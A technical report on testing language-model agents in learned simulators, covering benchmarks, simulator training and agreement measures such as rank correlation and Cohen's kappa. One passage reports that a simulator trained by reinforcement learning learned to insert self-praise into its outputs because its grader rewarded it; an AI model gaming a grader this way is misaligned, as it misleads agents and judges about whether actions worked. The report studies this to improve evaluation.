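# Scoring language-model agents in learned simulators: when simulated rankings and success rates match the real environment

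## What it means to test an agent in a learned simulator

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the response. The actions may be clicks on a website, calls to a software tool, moves in a text game or messages to a customer. A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a second model that stands in for the website, tool, game or customer. It predicts the response to the agent's latest action, given the history of the interaction. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models for text, describes their use in training agents, helping them plan and testing them. In a test, the developer runs the agent in the simulator, counts the tasks it completes, and treats the count as a forecast of how the agent would do on the real system.

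### The loop and the score

Text adventure games show the basic loop simply, since each command the player types is an action and each reply from the game is an observation. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) uses the opening of Zork, a game from 1980, as an example. The screen first describes a field, a white house and a small mailbox. The player types a command to open the mailbox, and the game reports a leaflet inside. The player then takes the leaflet, and the game confirms it.

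The game program tracks where every object is and which doors are locked, but the player sees only part of this, so an agent has to act on its memory of the whole exchange. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this process. At step *t*, the agent has a history of all earlier observations, actions and rewards, and its policy uses that history to assign a probability to each possible next action. The agent samples an action, the environment moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a new observation. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

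With a learned simulator, the loop stays the same, except that a model predicts the observation. At each turn, the simulator in *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) predicts the next text the agent will read and a 1 or a 0. A 1 means the agent has completed the task, and a 0 means it has either failed or is still working. The same model therefore predicts both how the environment responds and whether the agent has completed the task, and it can be wrong about either.

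In a hand-written environment the verdict comes from a rule. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built an online store in which an agent receives a shopping instruction and must buy a matching product. At the purchase the program computes a reward:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit (1 or 0)}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

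The factor in front lowers the reward when the product is the wrong kind, such as butter instead of a plant-based meat. Only a reward of exactly 1 counts as success. Yao and colleagues report both the average reward (times 100) and the success rate, which can rank agents differently. An extra round of reinforcement learning raised their agent's average reward from 59.9 to 62.4, while its success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. The drop is about two instructions in a test set of 500, so it is weak evidence that the extra training did harm.

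A success rate averages over the tasks in the test set. It also averages over random variation between runs, because an agent that samples its actions may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. The average doesn't show which tasks an agent solved, so two agents that each succeed 40% of the time may have solved entirely different tasks.

### Why developers avoid the live system

Some real actions are slow. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, points to machine-learning engineering, where a single action, such as training a model, can take days, and to science, where checking a result can take months. Websites respond in seconds, but an agent working in someone's live account can move money or do other irreversible damage.

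Harmless browsing also costs money. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents across many benchmarks, reports that one pass over 300 tasks on live websites cost $171 with one agent and $1,610 with another. The cheaper agent scored higher, 42.3% against 39.3%. A simulator would not eliminate this cost, because the agent's own model still has to run.

Live sites also change. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, drew 650 tasks at random from a collection of web tasks made in 2023 and found that 47% either no longer worked or had an outdated reference solution. Constant change makes success hard to check by machine, as *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes, so testers rely on human judges or another language model. The automatic judge that Xue and colleagues developed agreed with human judges about 85% of the time, so live success rates also contain measurement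 error. *WebCanvas* (2024) identifies the location of the agent's IP address as another source of variation and therefore recommends a consistent set-up.

### Recordings, hand-coded copies and learned simulators

The simplest substitute for a live site is a recording. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) hired crowd workers to carry out tasks on 137 websites, saved the pages along the way, and kept 2,350 tasks after checking. Xue and colleagues later found nearly half of this collection out of date. The agent is tested one step at a time. It receives the task, one saved page and the list of correct earlier actions, and has to name which element of the page to use next and what to do with it. A step counts as correct if both the element and the action match the recording, and a task counts only if every step is correct. On websites that also appeared in training, the model with the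 best step score got 52.0% of steps and 5.2% of tasks right.

This method never tests whether an agent can recover from its own mistake, because the grader puts the agent back on the recorded path before each new step. It also cannot evaluate what happens when an agent leaves that path for a good reason.

A WebShop episode printed by Yao and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. The task is to buy white blackout shades that measure 66 inches by 66 and are easy to install. A human expert took eight actions and earned a reward of 1. The expert searched for white shades with the measurements written out in words, opened a product, went back, and searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades". The expert then opened a different product, selected the size and the white cordless version, and bought it. The trained agent took three actions and earned a reward of 0.2. It searched with a query that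 gave the width as 65 inches, opened a product, and bought it without selecting any options.

Suppose a tester has only the recording of the expert's trip. The agent's first query differs from the expert's, and the recording contains no results page for it, so the tester cannot know which products it would have returned and can only mark the agent as failing at step one. In this case the agent did fail, so the mark happens to be correct. But an agent that opened with the expert's second query would get the same mark, even though that query led straight to the right shades. There may be other good routes that no one recorded, since WebShop accepts any product that satisfies the instruction. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own data, where a task fails at once if the agent takes an action that nobody saved, even if that action belongs to another valid path. The problem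 may also affect comparisons between models, since *WebCanvas* found that models that were competitive in static offline tests did not necessarily remain so on live sites.

A hand-coded copy of the environment does not have this problem. The WebShop program runs any query through its own search engine and returns a page. The limit of such copies is the labour of writing them. Xue and colleagues observe that a full replica of a modern website is so hard to make that sandboxes cover few sites. *WebRetriever* (2026) attributes a shift toward live benchmarks to the shortcomings of offline ones.

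A learned simulator also returns a page for any query, and nobody has to write its rules, because it draws on logs of past interactions or on what a general language model learned in training. But the page is a guess, so the value of the test depends on how accurate that guess is. *From Word to World* (Li et al.) gives examples of both accurate and inaccurate results. When an agent searched for a type of men's loungewear, the simulated store listed the same first product as the WebShop program, with the same product code and price of $43.59. A model could not have worked out those details from the query, so they presumably came from its training data. When the request was for the identification codes of Japanese banks, the real service returned AEON Bank and others with their codes, while the simulator returned a well-formed list that included a "Mukamal Bank" with the code 01234567.

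### The usual test environments, and what "real" means

Four hand-coded programs recur in research on learned simulators.

- **WebShop** holds about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon and 12,087 shopping instructions written by crowd workers. The agent can search, click buttons and buy, and buying ends the episode.
- **TextWorld** generates text games from logical rules, such as that keys open locks and containers hold things. The same command in the same situation always has the same effect, and the program knows the exact state of the game.
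- **ALFWorld**, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), turns household chores into text games that run on the TextWorld engine. There are six types of task, such as cooling an object and putting it in its place, and the agent often has to search drawers and cabinets first. Each game mirrors a room in a visual simulator.
- **ScienceWorld**, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), has 30 kinds of elementary-school science task set in ten locations, with simplified physics for heat, circuits and living things. Any route to the goal counts: an agent may melt ice on a stove, over a campfire or by leaving it on the counter.

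In most studies, one of these programs serves as the real environment. The "real" success rates in *From Word to World* come from all four. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) has an agent attempt each task once in the real environment and once in the simulator, and for its text-game tests the real environment is ALFWorld or ScienceWorld. Because ALFWorld is a text game, even perfect agreement with it would not be evidence that a simulator matches a physical kitchen.

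The programs themselves also differ from the world, and the original papers measured some of that difference. Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent on ALFWorld's text games, where it completed 40% of tasks in familiar rooms. In the visual version of those rooms, where it also had to recognise objects and move around, it completed 19%. When it was given perfect recognition and movement, it completed 37%, so most of the loss came from these two skills, which the text game doesn't require.

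Yao and colleagues tested three WebShop agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites and scored their results on 100 instructions by hand. The simplest agent pasted the instruction into the search box and bought the first result. The second had learned from human demonstrations, and the third had the same training followed by reinforcement learning.

| Agent | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
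| Buys the first result | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| With added reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |

The trained agents did nearly as well on Amazon as in WebShop, and somewhat worse on eBay. The simplest agent doubled its success rate on Amazon, which Yao and colleagues attribute to Amazon's better search engine. These results are encouraging for WebShop as a stand-in for real sites, but the trial was small (a two-point gap means two purchases) and used agents and websites from 2022.

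A few studies compare a learned simulator with live services. *C-World* (2026) ran the same 50 tasks with simulated responses and with calls to real online services, and the two rankings of models had a correlation of 0.883, on a scale where 1 means the same order and -1 the reverse. Most of the evidence, however, is about agreement with a benchmark program, which does not establish agreement with the open web.

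### Three questions about agreement

Whatever plays the part of the real environment, a simulated score can agree with it in more than one sense.

A simulator can match the real environment in three ways. It can rank agents in the same order, which is all a developer needs to choose between two of them. It can give the same average success rate, which matters to someone deciding whether an agent is good enough to release. And it can give the same result on each task, which is necessary for finding the tasks on which an agent fails.

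If every task has the same outcome in the simulator as in the real environment, the success rates must match, and if the success rates match for every agent, so must the ranking. But a matching ranking does not guarantee matching success rates, and matching success rates do not guarantee the same outcome on each task. In the WebShop trial above, the three agents ranked the same on Amazon as in the copy, but one agent's success rate doubled on Amazon. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) examined eight simulated attempts at each of 320 ALFWorld games and counted 45 false successes and 97 false failures. Those 142 wrong verdicts are 5.5% of the 2,560 attempts, but because the two kinds of error partly cancel, the simulated success rate would be only about two points too low.

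Researchers prioritize different kinds of agreement between simulated and real results. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), on simulators for robots, requires a simulator to preserve rankings, predictions of success and patterns of risk, but uses the correlation between real and simulated scores as its key measure. Task-by-task agreement is the strictest standard and the hardest to check, because an agent that samples its actions can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next in the same environment.

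## How a simulator is built and run as a test environment

In a simulated evaluation, errors can enter through the starting state, through any of the predicted responses, or through the verdict.

### One evaluation, turn by turn

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) prints the starting state of an ALFWorld game in which the agent must cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The agent gets a list of the furniture in the room, including ten cabinets, a fridge and a countertop. The simulator gets the same list plus a text, hidden from the agent, that gives the contents of most of these places. Cabinet 3 holds a mug, cabinet 4 is empty, and another mug is on the countertop. Without this text, the simulator would have to make up what the agent finds in each place, and a mug in the wrong cabinet could make the task easier or harder than the real one.

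The hidden text can be wrong. Li and colleagues print the text for a ScienceWorld task that asks the agent to measure the melting point of tin, which is somewhere around the kitchen. The kitchen's entry repeats the bathroom's description almost word for word, so the simulator has no description of the room that matters most and would have to supply one from its training. For TextWorld and WebShop, the simulator has no hidden text and starts from what the agent sees, because TextWorld does not expose its full starting state and WebShop's catalogue is too large to fit in a prompt.

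After that the two models take turns. The agent reasons about what it has read and chooses an action. The simulator receives the action but not the reasoning, and returns a prediction:

$$(\hat S_n, \hat R_n) = W(S_0, A_1, \hat S_1, \dots, A_{n-1}, \hat S_{n-1}, A_n)$$

Here $S_0$ is the starting state, $A_n$ is the agent's latest action, $\hat S_n$ is the predicted response and $\hat R_n$ is the success flag, 1 or 0. The hats mark predictions, which appear on both sides of the equation because, from the second turn on, the simulator's input includes its own earlier predictions, treated as if they were the history of a real environment. If it wrongly reports a locked door at turn 3, the history still lists the door as locked at turn 10.

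The rollout ends when the flag turns to 1, the agent stops, or the number of turns reaches a limit. The tester repeats this for every task and agent, and averages the verdicts.

### Who declares success

When the simulator sets the success flag itself, as in the set-up of Li and colleagues, the flag can be harder to predict than the page. A WebShop episode ends with a thank-you page after any purchase, so the page does not show whether the product was right. To set the flag correctly, the simulator has to reproduce the outcome of WebShop's reward formula. In ScienceWorld the simulator has more information, because the hidden text includes the game's checklist of goals. For the tin task, the list contains "focus on correct answer box" without naming the box. The instruction assigns the blue box to melting points above 200 °C, so the simulator has to supply tin's melting point, about 232 °C,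 to identify the correct box.

Some world models make such decisions with a separate output head, a small classifier that takes the language model's internal representation of the exchange as input and returns a label instead of text. Li and colleagues object that the outputs in earlier work of this kind come from a fixed set designed for one domain. That restriction matters little for a verdict of success or failure.

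A tester can also have a judge make the decision instead of the simulator. The judge is usually another language model that reads the finished rollout. *C-World* combines judges with ordinary program checks. The program checks the log to see whether each tool call had valid arguments, whether the calls came in the required order, and how many different sources the agent used. Three language models then vote on matters that need interpretation, such as whether the agent completed the task and whether its answer rests on what the tools returned. On 40 tasks, the three judges' rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.76, 0.73, and 0.69, close to the correlation of 0.77 among human annotators.

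That comparison does not cover the problem specific to simulation. A judge can check whether the agent's answer follows from the simulated log, but not whether the log is true. If the simulator invents a flight and the agent books it, the answer will match the log even though the flight doesn't exist.

Verdicts matter as much as page text because the simulated success rate is the average of the verdicts. Suppose a simulator predicts every page perfectly but marks one in ten failed attempts as a success. An agent that really completes 30% of tasks would score 37%, and one that completes 60% would score 64%. The weaker agent gains more, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 27. Inspecting the pages would not reveal the error. A simulator can also get a product description wrong and still give the right verdict, because the agent never needed the description.

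### Fine-tuning a model on recorded responses

The most direct way to build a simulator is to record an agent acting in the real environment and train a language model to predict the environment's responses. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the agent. It produced 40,000 trajectories each in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld and 70,000 in WebShop, all of at most 50 turns. Each environment had between 2,120 and 3,930 training games, so GPT-4o played each game about 16 to 19 times. Li and colleagues kept the failures as well as the successes, since a simulator trained only on successful play has few examples of how the environment responds to mistakes.

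A fifth environment, StableToolBench, is a collection of calls to online services. It contributed 160,000 exchanges, each with only one request and one response.

Li and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four graphics processors. They wrote each trajectory as a dialogue, with the agent's actions in place of the user's messages and the environment's responses in place of the chatbot's answers. The models learned to produce those responses.

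Predictions were scored by exact match. The model receives a real history up to some point and a real action, and its prediction counts as correct only if both the response and the success flag are identical to the real ones. For comparison, seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025 did the same task with no training on it, first with instructions alone and then with three worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the best commercial model in each environment next to the fine-tuned Qwen model.

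| Exact match (%) | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompted model, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| Best prompted model, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 66.1 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model beat far larger ones in every environment, but not all of the gap reflects a difference in understanding. With three examples, GPT-5's score in ScienceWorld rose from 13% to 49%. The examples can hardly have taught it how heat and circuits work, and more likely showed it how the game phrases its replies. Wording also affected scores in TextWorld. When an agent examined a wooden door, the real game answered "it is what it is, a wooden door", while the simulator wrote that the door looks well-built. Exact match counts this as an error, although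 no agent would act differently because of it, so Li and colleagues treat the TextWorld figure as a lower bound. For StableToolBench they added a looser measure based on shared words, on which the fine-tuned model scored 79% and the best prompted one 14%.

How much data a simulator needs depends on the environment. In the three text games, accuracy stopped improving at about 20,000 trajectories, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 7 billion. Accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 trajectories in WebShop and was still improving at 160,000 in StableToolBench. This fits the fact that a model can learn the finite rules of a text game but has to memorise or guess most of the contents of a store or of thousands of online services. Li and colleagues also trained one model on 1,000 trajectories from each of several environments. The mixture helped, especially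 in TextWorld and WebShop, but hurt in StableToolBench.

### Prompting a model that already exists

Fine-tuning requires access to the real environment and thousands of runs in it, which the developer may not have. The World Engine, the simulator in *C-World*, needs no training. It covers 5,571 tools from 204 common applications and runs on gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview, a small commercial model from Google.

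The developers sorted the tools into categories such as email, calendar and code hosting, and wrote a card for each category by hand. Each card describes what responses in that category look like, which fields they contain and how they commonly fail, and gives a few examples. When the agent calls a tool, the model receives the card, the tool's schema (the formal list of its inputs) and a log of the session so far, and writes the response. The log helps keep responses consistent. For example, if the agent created a calendar event earlier, a later request for that day's events should include it.

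Because nothing in this design is specific to one tool, the World Engine can also simulate responses from tools that have no example of their own or that nobody has built yet. The same generality means that a card can describe how an email search presents its results, but not which emails are in the mailbox. Unless the session log shows which emails are there, the model has to invent them, so two agents that search the same mailbox may find different emails.

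Another component, the state controller, sits between the agent and the tools and deliberately injects failures: a timeout, an expired session, a truncated response, or a new user requirement partway through the task. It works with both real and simulated tools. The turn at which a failure occurs varies randomly between agents, but each agent gets the same number of failures of each type. Testers don't have this control over the failures of a live service.

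*C-World* supports its World Engine with evidence that rankings of agents agree, which does not show how often an individual response is right.

### Training one simulator for many environments

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a third approach, in which a general simulator is trained on many environments and takes the details of a particular one from its prompt. It covers seven domains: tool calls, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. For the last three, the model reads and writes structured text listing the elements on the screen instead of images. The two versions have 35 billion and 397 billion parameters.

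The training data contain more than 10 million trajectories. Some come from machines the team set up for agents to work on around the clock, some from public material such as recordings of terminal sessions, and some from the company's earlier work on agents. All trajectories share a format in which a prompt describes the job, the available actions and the starting state, gives examples, and may add an instruction about how the simulation should go. One sample prompt specifies an Ubuntu machine with a list of installed software and includes an instruction to let a large download finish, then make the unpacking fail because the disk is full.

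Training went through three stages.

1. **Continued pre-training.** The model learned to predict environment responses in the same way as it had learned to predict any text. The team added material on law, medicine, finance and other fields, on the grounds that simulating a hospital's information system takes medical knowledge. It also reduced the weight of uninformative turns. Where a tool mostly echoed its input, only 5% of the text counted toward learning.
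2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learned to reason before it predicts. For each of 10,250 recorded situations, a general reasoning model wrote three attempts, and a judge selected the best one and discarded it if it was still too poor. This left 7,094 examples.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** On a further 92,308 trajectories, the model made predictions and received a reward for their quality. Nine tenths of the reward came from a language model that graded the prediction, and one tenth from program checks with a definite right answer.

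In the last stage, the simulator learned to add self-praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because the grader gave higher marks to responses that contained it. The team countered this with the program checks and by requiring exact matches wherever the real response is fully determined. Such messages would be especially harmful in a test environment, because they give both the agent and a judge that later reads the log reason to believe that the action worked.

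The team reports that what the model learns in one domain carries over to others. In one experiment, the team applied the third stage to a model with no earlier simulator training, using only terminal data. The model's score rose by 14 points on terminals, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on search and 5 on tool calls. Even with general training, the simulator needs a good starting state. Agents trained for tool use in a simulator without detailed instructions about the environment did no better on one real benchmark than before training (31.5% against 32.4%), while agents trained in one with such instructions reached 36.1%.

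For web search, the simulator's prompt contains the answer the agent is looking for and an instruction not to reveal it. Including the answer keeps the simulated search results consistent with the task, but if the simulator revealed it, the agent would be credited with a success it had not earned.

### How well the predictions match, one step at a time

Three benchmarks from 2026 grade simulators on single responses, and they differ in what they count as correct.

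AgentWorldBench, which the Qwen Team published with its simulator, has 2,170 samples. The team ran five strong agents on nine existing benchmarks, recorded the environments' real responses, and selected turns for a simulator to predict, including the first and last turns of the text-based runs. The language model GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real response and grades its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. It requires an exact match only for content that follows from the record, such as the text of a file the agent has just written, and accepts a plausible value for details that cannot be inferred from the record, such as a process number or a program's version.

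On a scale from 0 to 100, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7, GPT-5.4 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 57.8. The same Qwen model scored 54.7 before its simulator training. Search was the hardest domain by far, with a best score of 37.8, compared with 70.1 for tool calls. Qwen's lead over GPT-5.4 is less than half a point, which means little by itself. The comparison is also uneven because the Qwen models, unlike their competitors, were trained on the five grading criteria, which supplied most of the reward in their last training stage.

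*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses much stricter grading and separates two results of a tool call that AgentWorldBench grades together: the reply that the agent reads and the change in the system's stored data, which the agent doesn't see. The benchmark has 400 samples from 167 small programs, such as a fund management system or a login service. For each sample, the model receives all the stored data, the agent's call and the tool's source code, and must produce the reply and a list of changes to the data. Running the program gives the correct answer for both.

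This ought to be easier than real simulation, because the model has no hidden state to reconstruct. Liu and colleagues tested seven leading models with their reasoning modes switched off. When a call changed nothing, the models were right about the data at least 99% of the time. When it did change something, they were right in only 10% to 23% of cases. The results for GLM-5, the model with the best replies overall, show how far the two measures diverge:

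| Items of data that the call changes | Reply correct | Stored data correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 100% |
| 1–2 | 94% | 44% |
| 3–6 | 82% | 14% |
| 7–12 | 70% | 28% |

The rise in the last row is an artefact. Many calls in that group repeat the same change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, and a model that recognises the pattern gets all ten right.

In one sample, a model must predict the effects of verifying a one-time password. The program marks the code as used, updates a counter and the session, records that verification took place, and stores the time. Six of the seven models gave the correct reply, but none got all five changes right. Expecting the stored time is somewhat unfair, since it comes from the computer's clock when the program runs and a model could not work it out, but most of the models missed other changes too. This kind of error is hard to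 notice at first in an evaluation, because the agent reads that the code is valid and carries on. The mistake shows up only when a later response depends on data that the simulator failed to update. For four of the models, between 50% and 64% of the wrong updates involving three or more changes came with a fully correct reply.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples. It got the data right in 45.3% of all samples, compared with 42.3% for the best large model. On calls with exactly five changes, it was right only 2% of the time, no better than the other models. Some groups in this benchmark contain as few as four samples, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

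The newest of the three, *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026), comes from Patronus AI, a company with its own simulator. It contains 1,632 items from programming, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Each item tests one of 19 skills, such as enforcing a permission or remembering a value from many turns ago. The correct response comes from executing the final action. Programs check the clear cases and a language model judges the rest. A prediction fails if any value in it is wrong.

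GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 26.4%. Claude's score understates its ability because it refused 41% of the items, nearly always due to safeguards against cybersecurity misuse. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model came 15th of 20 with 14.5%, and Patronus AI's own simulator came 19th with 5.2%. On AgentWorldBench, the same Qwen model scored 56.4, above Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two benchmarks use different items and compare different models, and Saban and colleagues did not test the larger Qwen model. Still, the results suggest that training a model specifically as a simulator gives it less of a general advantage than its AgentWorldBench score implied.

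Across all 20 models, success averaged 43.5% when the action changed nothing and 5.1% when it changed something that the action did not name. Success fell from 42.3% to 11.4% when the answer depended on an event more than 40 turns back. In a typical miss, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that a player had crafted one more item, although the player had already used up the game's crafting quota. The prediction was plausible given only the final action, but it conflicted with a limit from eleven turns earlier.

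Saban and colleagues caution against concluding that distance in the record causes the errors. Nearly all the items with far-reaching effects are long artificial audits, which have many values to get right and use the researchers' own program as the real environment. When they compared near and distant items built from the same template, the difference disappeared. The benchmark does establish that current models often fail to keep track of a long and intricate hidden state. How much that matters for a test depends on whether its tasks involve such a state.

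### Why a high single-step score is not enough

In all of these measurements, the simulator receives a correct history. In a rollout it has to work from its own earlier predictions, and Saban and colleagues state that their benchmark does not show how errors build up. If errors were independent, a simulator with the 98.6% accuracy of the fine-tuned Qwen model in ScienceWorld would get through 20 turns without a mistake in about 75% of rollouts. With the TextWorld figure of 70.6%, it would do so in about one rollout in a thousand.

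The TextWorld simulator does much better than that in practice. Li and colleagues let seven agents act in each simulator, repeated the agents' actions in the real environment, and divided the resulting success rate by the agents' success rate when they act directly in the real environment. A ratio near 1 means plans made in the simulator work about as well as those made in the real environment.

| Simulator (fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B) | Exact match | Replay success ÷ real success |
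|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 0.92 |

TextWorld has the lowest exact match of the four but the second-highest ratio, probably because most of its mismatches are differences of wording. It also helps that the sample TextWorld task spells out the steps in its instruction and that the agents complete over 99% of these games in the real environment. In WebShop, a mismatch can be a product that the real store would not have shown, and if that product is at the top of a results page, the agent may try to buy something that isn't available. A single-step score averages over both kinds of error, so a tester can't use it to determine which kind a simulator makes.

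The average also depends on which agents produced the benchmark's actions. All the text-based samples in AgentWorldBench come from two Claude models, and a weaker agent would put the simulator in situations those models seldom reach.

Single-step scores are least informative about whether a simulator judges task success correctly. AgentWorldBench, EnvSimBench and GlobeBench grade responses and changes of state, not whether the agent has completed its task. Exact match, as Li and colleagues define it, includes the success flag, but in a successful 20-turn rollout the correct flag is 0 for the first 19 turns. A simulator that always set the flag to 0 would be correct on at least 95% of turns in such rollouts, but it would give every agent a simulated success rate of zero.

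## How agreement with the real environment is measured

To check whether a simulator scores agents correctly, a tester has to compare whole rollouts. Each agent and task has up to three results: whether the agent succeeds in the real environment (*r*), whether it succeeds in the simulator (*s*), and whether the actions it chose in the simulator succeed when the tester repeats them in the real environment (*q*). Each result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Their averages over *N* tasks are the real success rate *R*, the simulated success rate *S* and the replay success rate *Q*.

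### The order of agents

Spearman's rho compares rankings. The tester ranks the agents by real success rate and again by simulated success rate, and takes the difference $d_j$ between agent *j*'s two ranks. With *n* agents and no ties:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Agents that tie share the average of their ranks. In that case rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks.

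Kendall's tau counts pairs of agents instead. A pair is concordant if the agent that does better in the real environment also does better in the simulator, and discordant if it does worse. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs and no ties:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is easier to interpret, because the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. Rho squares the differences in rank, so it penalises large displacements more. If two neighbours swap places in a ranking of five agents, rho is 0.9 and tau is 0.8. If the best agent drops to last place and the other four keep their order, rho falls to 0, but tau is 0.2 because six of the ten pairs are still in the right order.

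Neither measure depends on the success rates themselves, so a simulator that adds 20 points to every agent's score gets a perfect 1 on both. A swap at the top of the ranking also lowers both measures as much as a swap at the bottom, although a developer choosing one agent cares mostly about the top.

Pearson correlation between the success rates depends on their spacing, but a constant shift doesn't change it either. *PrimeSim* (2026), which studies robot simulators, therefore reports the average gap alongside both correlations. One simulator it tested had a rho of 0.90 and a Pearson correlation of 0.91, but its success rates for the three strongest of eight robot policies were 12 to 18 points too low.

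### The gap in success rate

The gap for one agent is *S* − *R*. A tester can average it over agents with or without its sign:

$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (S_j - R_j) \qquad \text{mean absolute gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j |S_j - R_j|$$

The signed version shows whether the simulator is too easy or too hard overall. But if it overrates one agent by 10 points and underrates another by 10, the signed average is zero. The absolute version avoids this, though errors can still cancel within a single agent's score. To find those, the tester has to sort the tasks by both verdicts:

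| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated success** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Simulated failure** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The real success rate is (TP + FN)/*N* and the simulated one is (TP + FP)/*N*. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$S - R = \frac{FP - FN}{N}, \qquad \text{share of wrong verdicts} = \frac{FP + FN}{N}$$

The gap between simulated and real success rates depends on the difference between the numbers of false positives and false negatives, so it can be small even when many verdicts are wrong. The share of wrong verdicts depends on the sum of the two numbers. Raw agreement is the share of correct verdicts, (TP + TN)/*N*, where TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and true negatives and *N* is the total number of verdicts.

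The term "false positive" has two meanings in this literature. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for tasks that an agent solves only in the simulator, but also describes these as tasks that fail on replay. The two can differ, since an agent may fail a task in its own real run even though the plan it found in the simulator would work in the real environment. The paper's counts use the first meaning, as does this report.

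### Perfect order, close averages, wrong tasks

In the following invented example, four agents attempt the same ten tasks. Each agent would get the same results if it tried again, so chance plays no part.

| Agent | Solves in the real environment | Solves in the simulator | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tasks 1–2 | Tasks 3–5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | Tasks 1–4 | Tasks 3–7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
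| C | Tasks 1–6 | Tasks 4–9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | Tasks 1–8 | Tasks 4–10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The real success rates are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the simulated ones are 30%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The agents rank in the same order in both, so rho and tau are both 1. The average over all four agents is 50% in the real environment and 52.5% in the simulator, and the mean absolute gap is 7.5 points. Agent C's two rates are identical because three false positives cancel three false negatives.

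Yet 21 of the 40 verdicts are wrong. A developer could safely use this simulator to choose agent D over agent C, but not to find out which tasks D fails. In the real environment, D fails only tasks 9 and 10, but the simulator marks both as successes and marks tasks 1 to 3, which D can already do, as failures.

### Base rates and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement on task-by-task verdicts can be high even when a simulator contains no information. If an agent succeeds on 6.5% of tasks, a simulator that always returns "fail" agrees with the real environment 93.5% of the time.

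Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ to expect if the simulator declared the same number of successes but spread them over the tasks at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = RS + (1-R)(1-S)$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. The simulator that always answers "fail" has a kappa of 0, because its observed and expected agreement are both 93.5%.

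The 6.5% figure comes from Huang and colleagues, who ran a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 200 WebShop tasks and found that it solved 13. They compared two learned simulators, one from *From Word to World* and a version of it that they had trained further. The counts and kappas below follow from the rates they published.

| Simulator | Raw agreement | Real successes identified | False positives | Kappa |
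|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "fail" | 93.5% | 0 of 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Original | 91.0% | 2 of 13 | 7 | 0.14 |
| Further trained | 92.5% | 3 of 13 | 5 | 0.25 |

Both learned simulators have lower raw agreement with the real environment than a simulator that ignores the agent. Kappa ranks the three more sensibly, and it also shows that the learned simulators provide little information about which tasks this agent can solve.

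The same thing happens when nearly everything succeeds. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tested how well a language model could judge whether simulated users had behaved correctly. A human had passed 90 of the 100 conversations. The judge agreed with the human on 77% of them, less than the 90% it would have reached by passing every conversation, and its kappa was 0.142.

In the invented example, agreement over all 40 verdicts is 47.5% and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is −0.05. Kappa for individual agents ranges from −0.32 to 0. Pooling the agents makes the simulator look slightly better because the pooled kappa partly reflects its correct prediction that D succeeds more often than A. The ranking already includes that information, so it seems better to calculate kappa separately for each agent.

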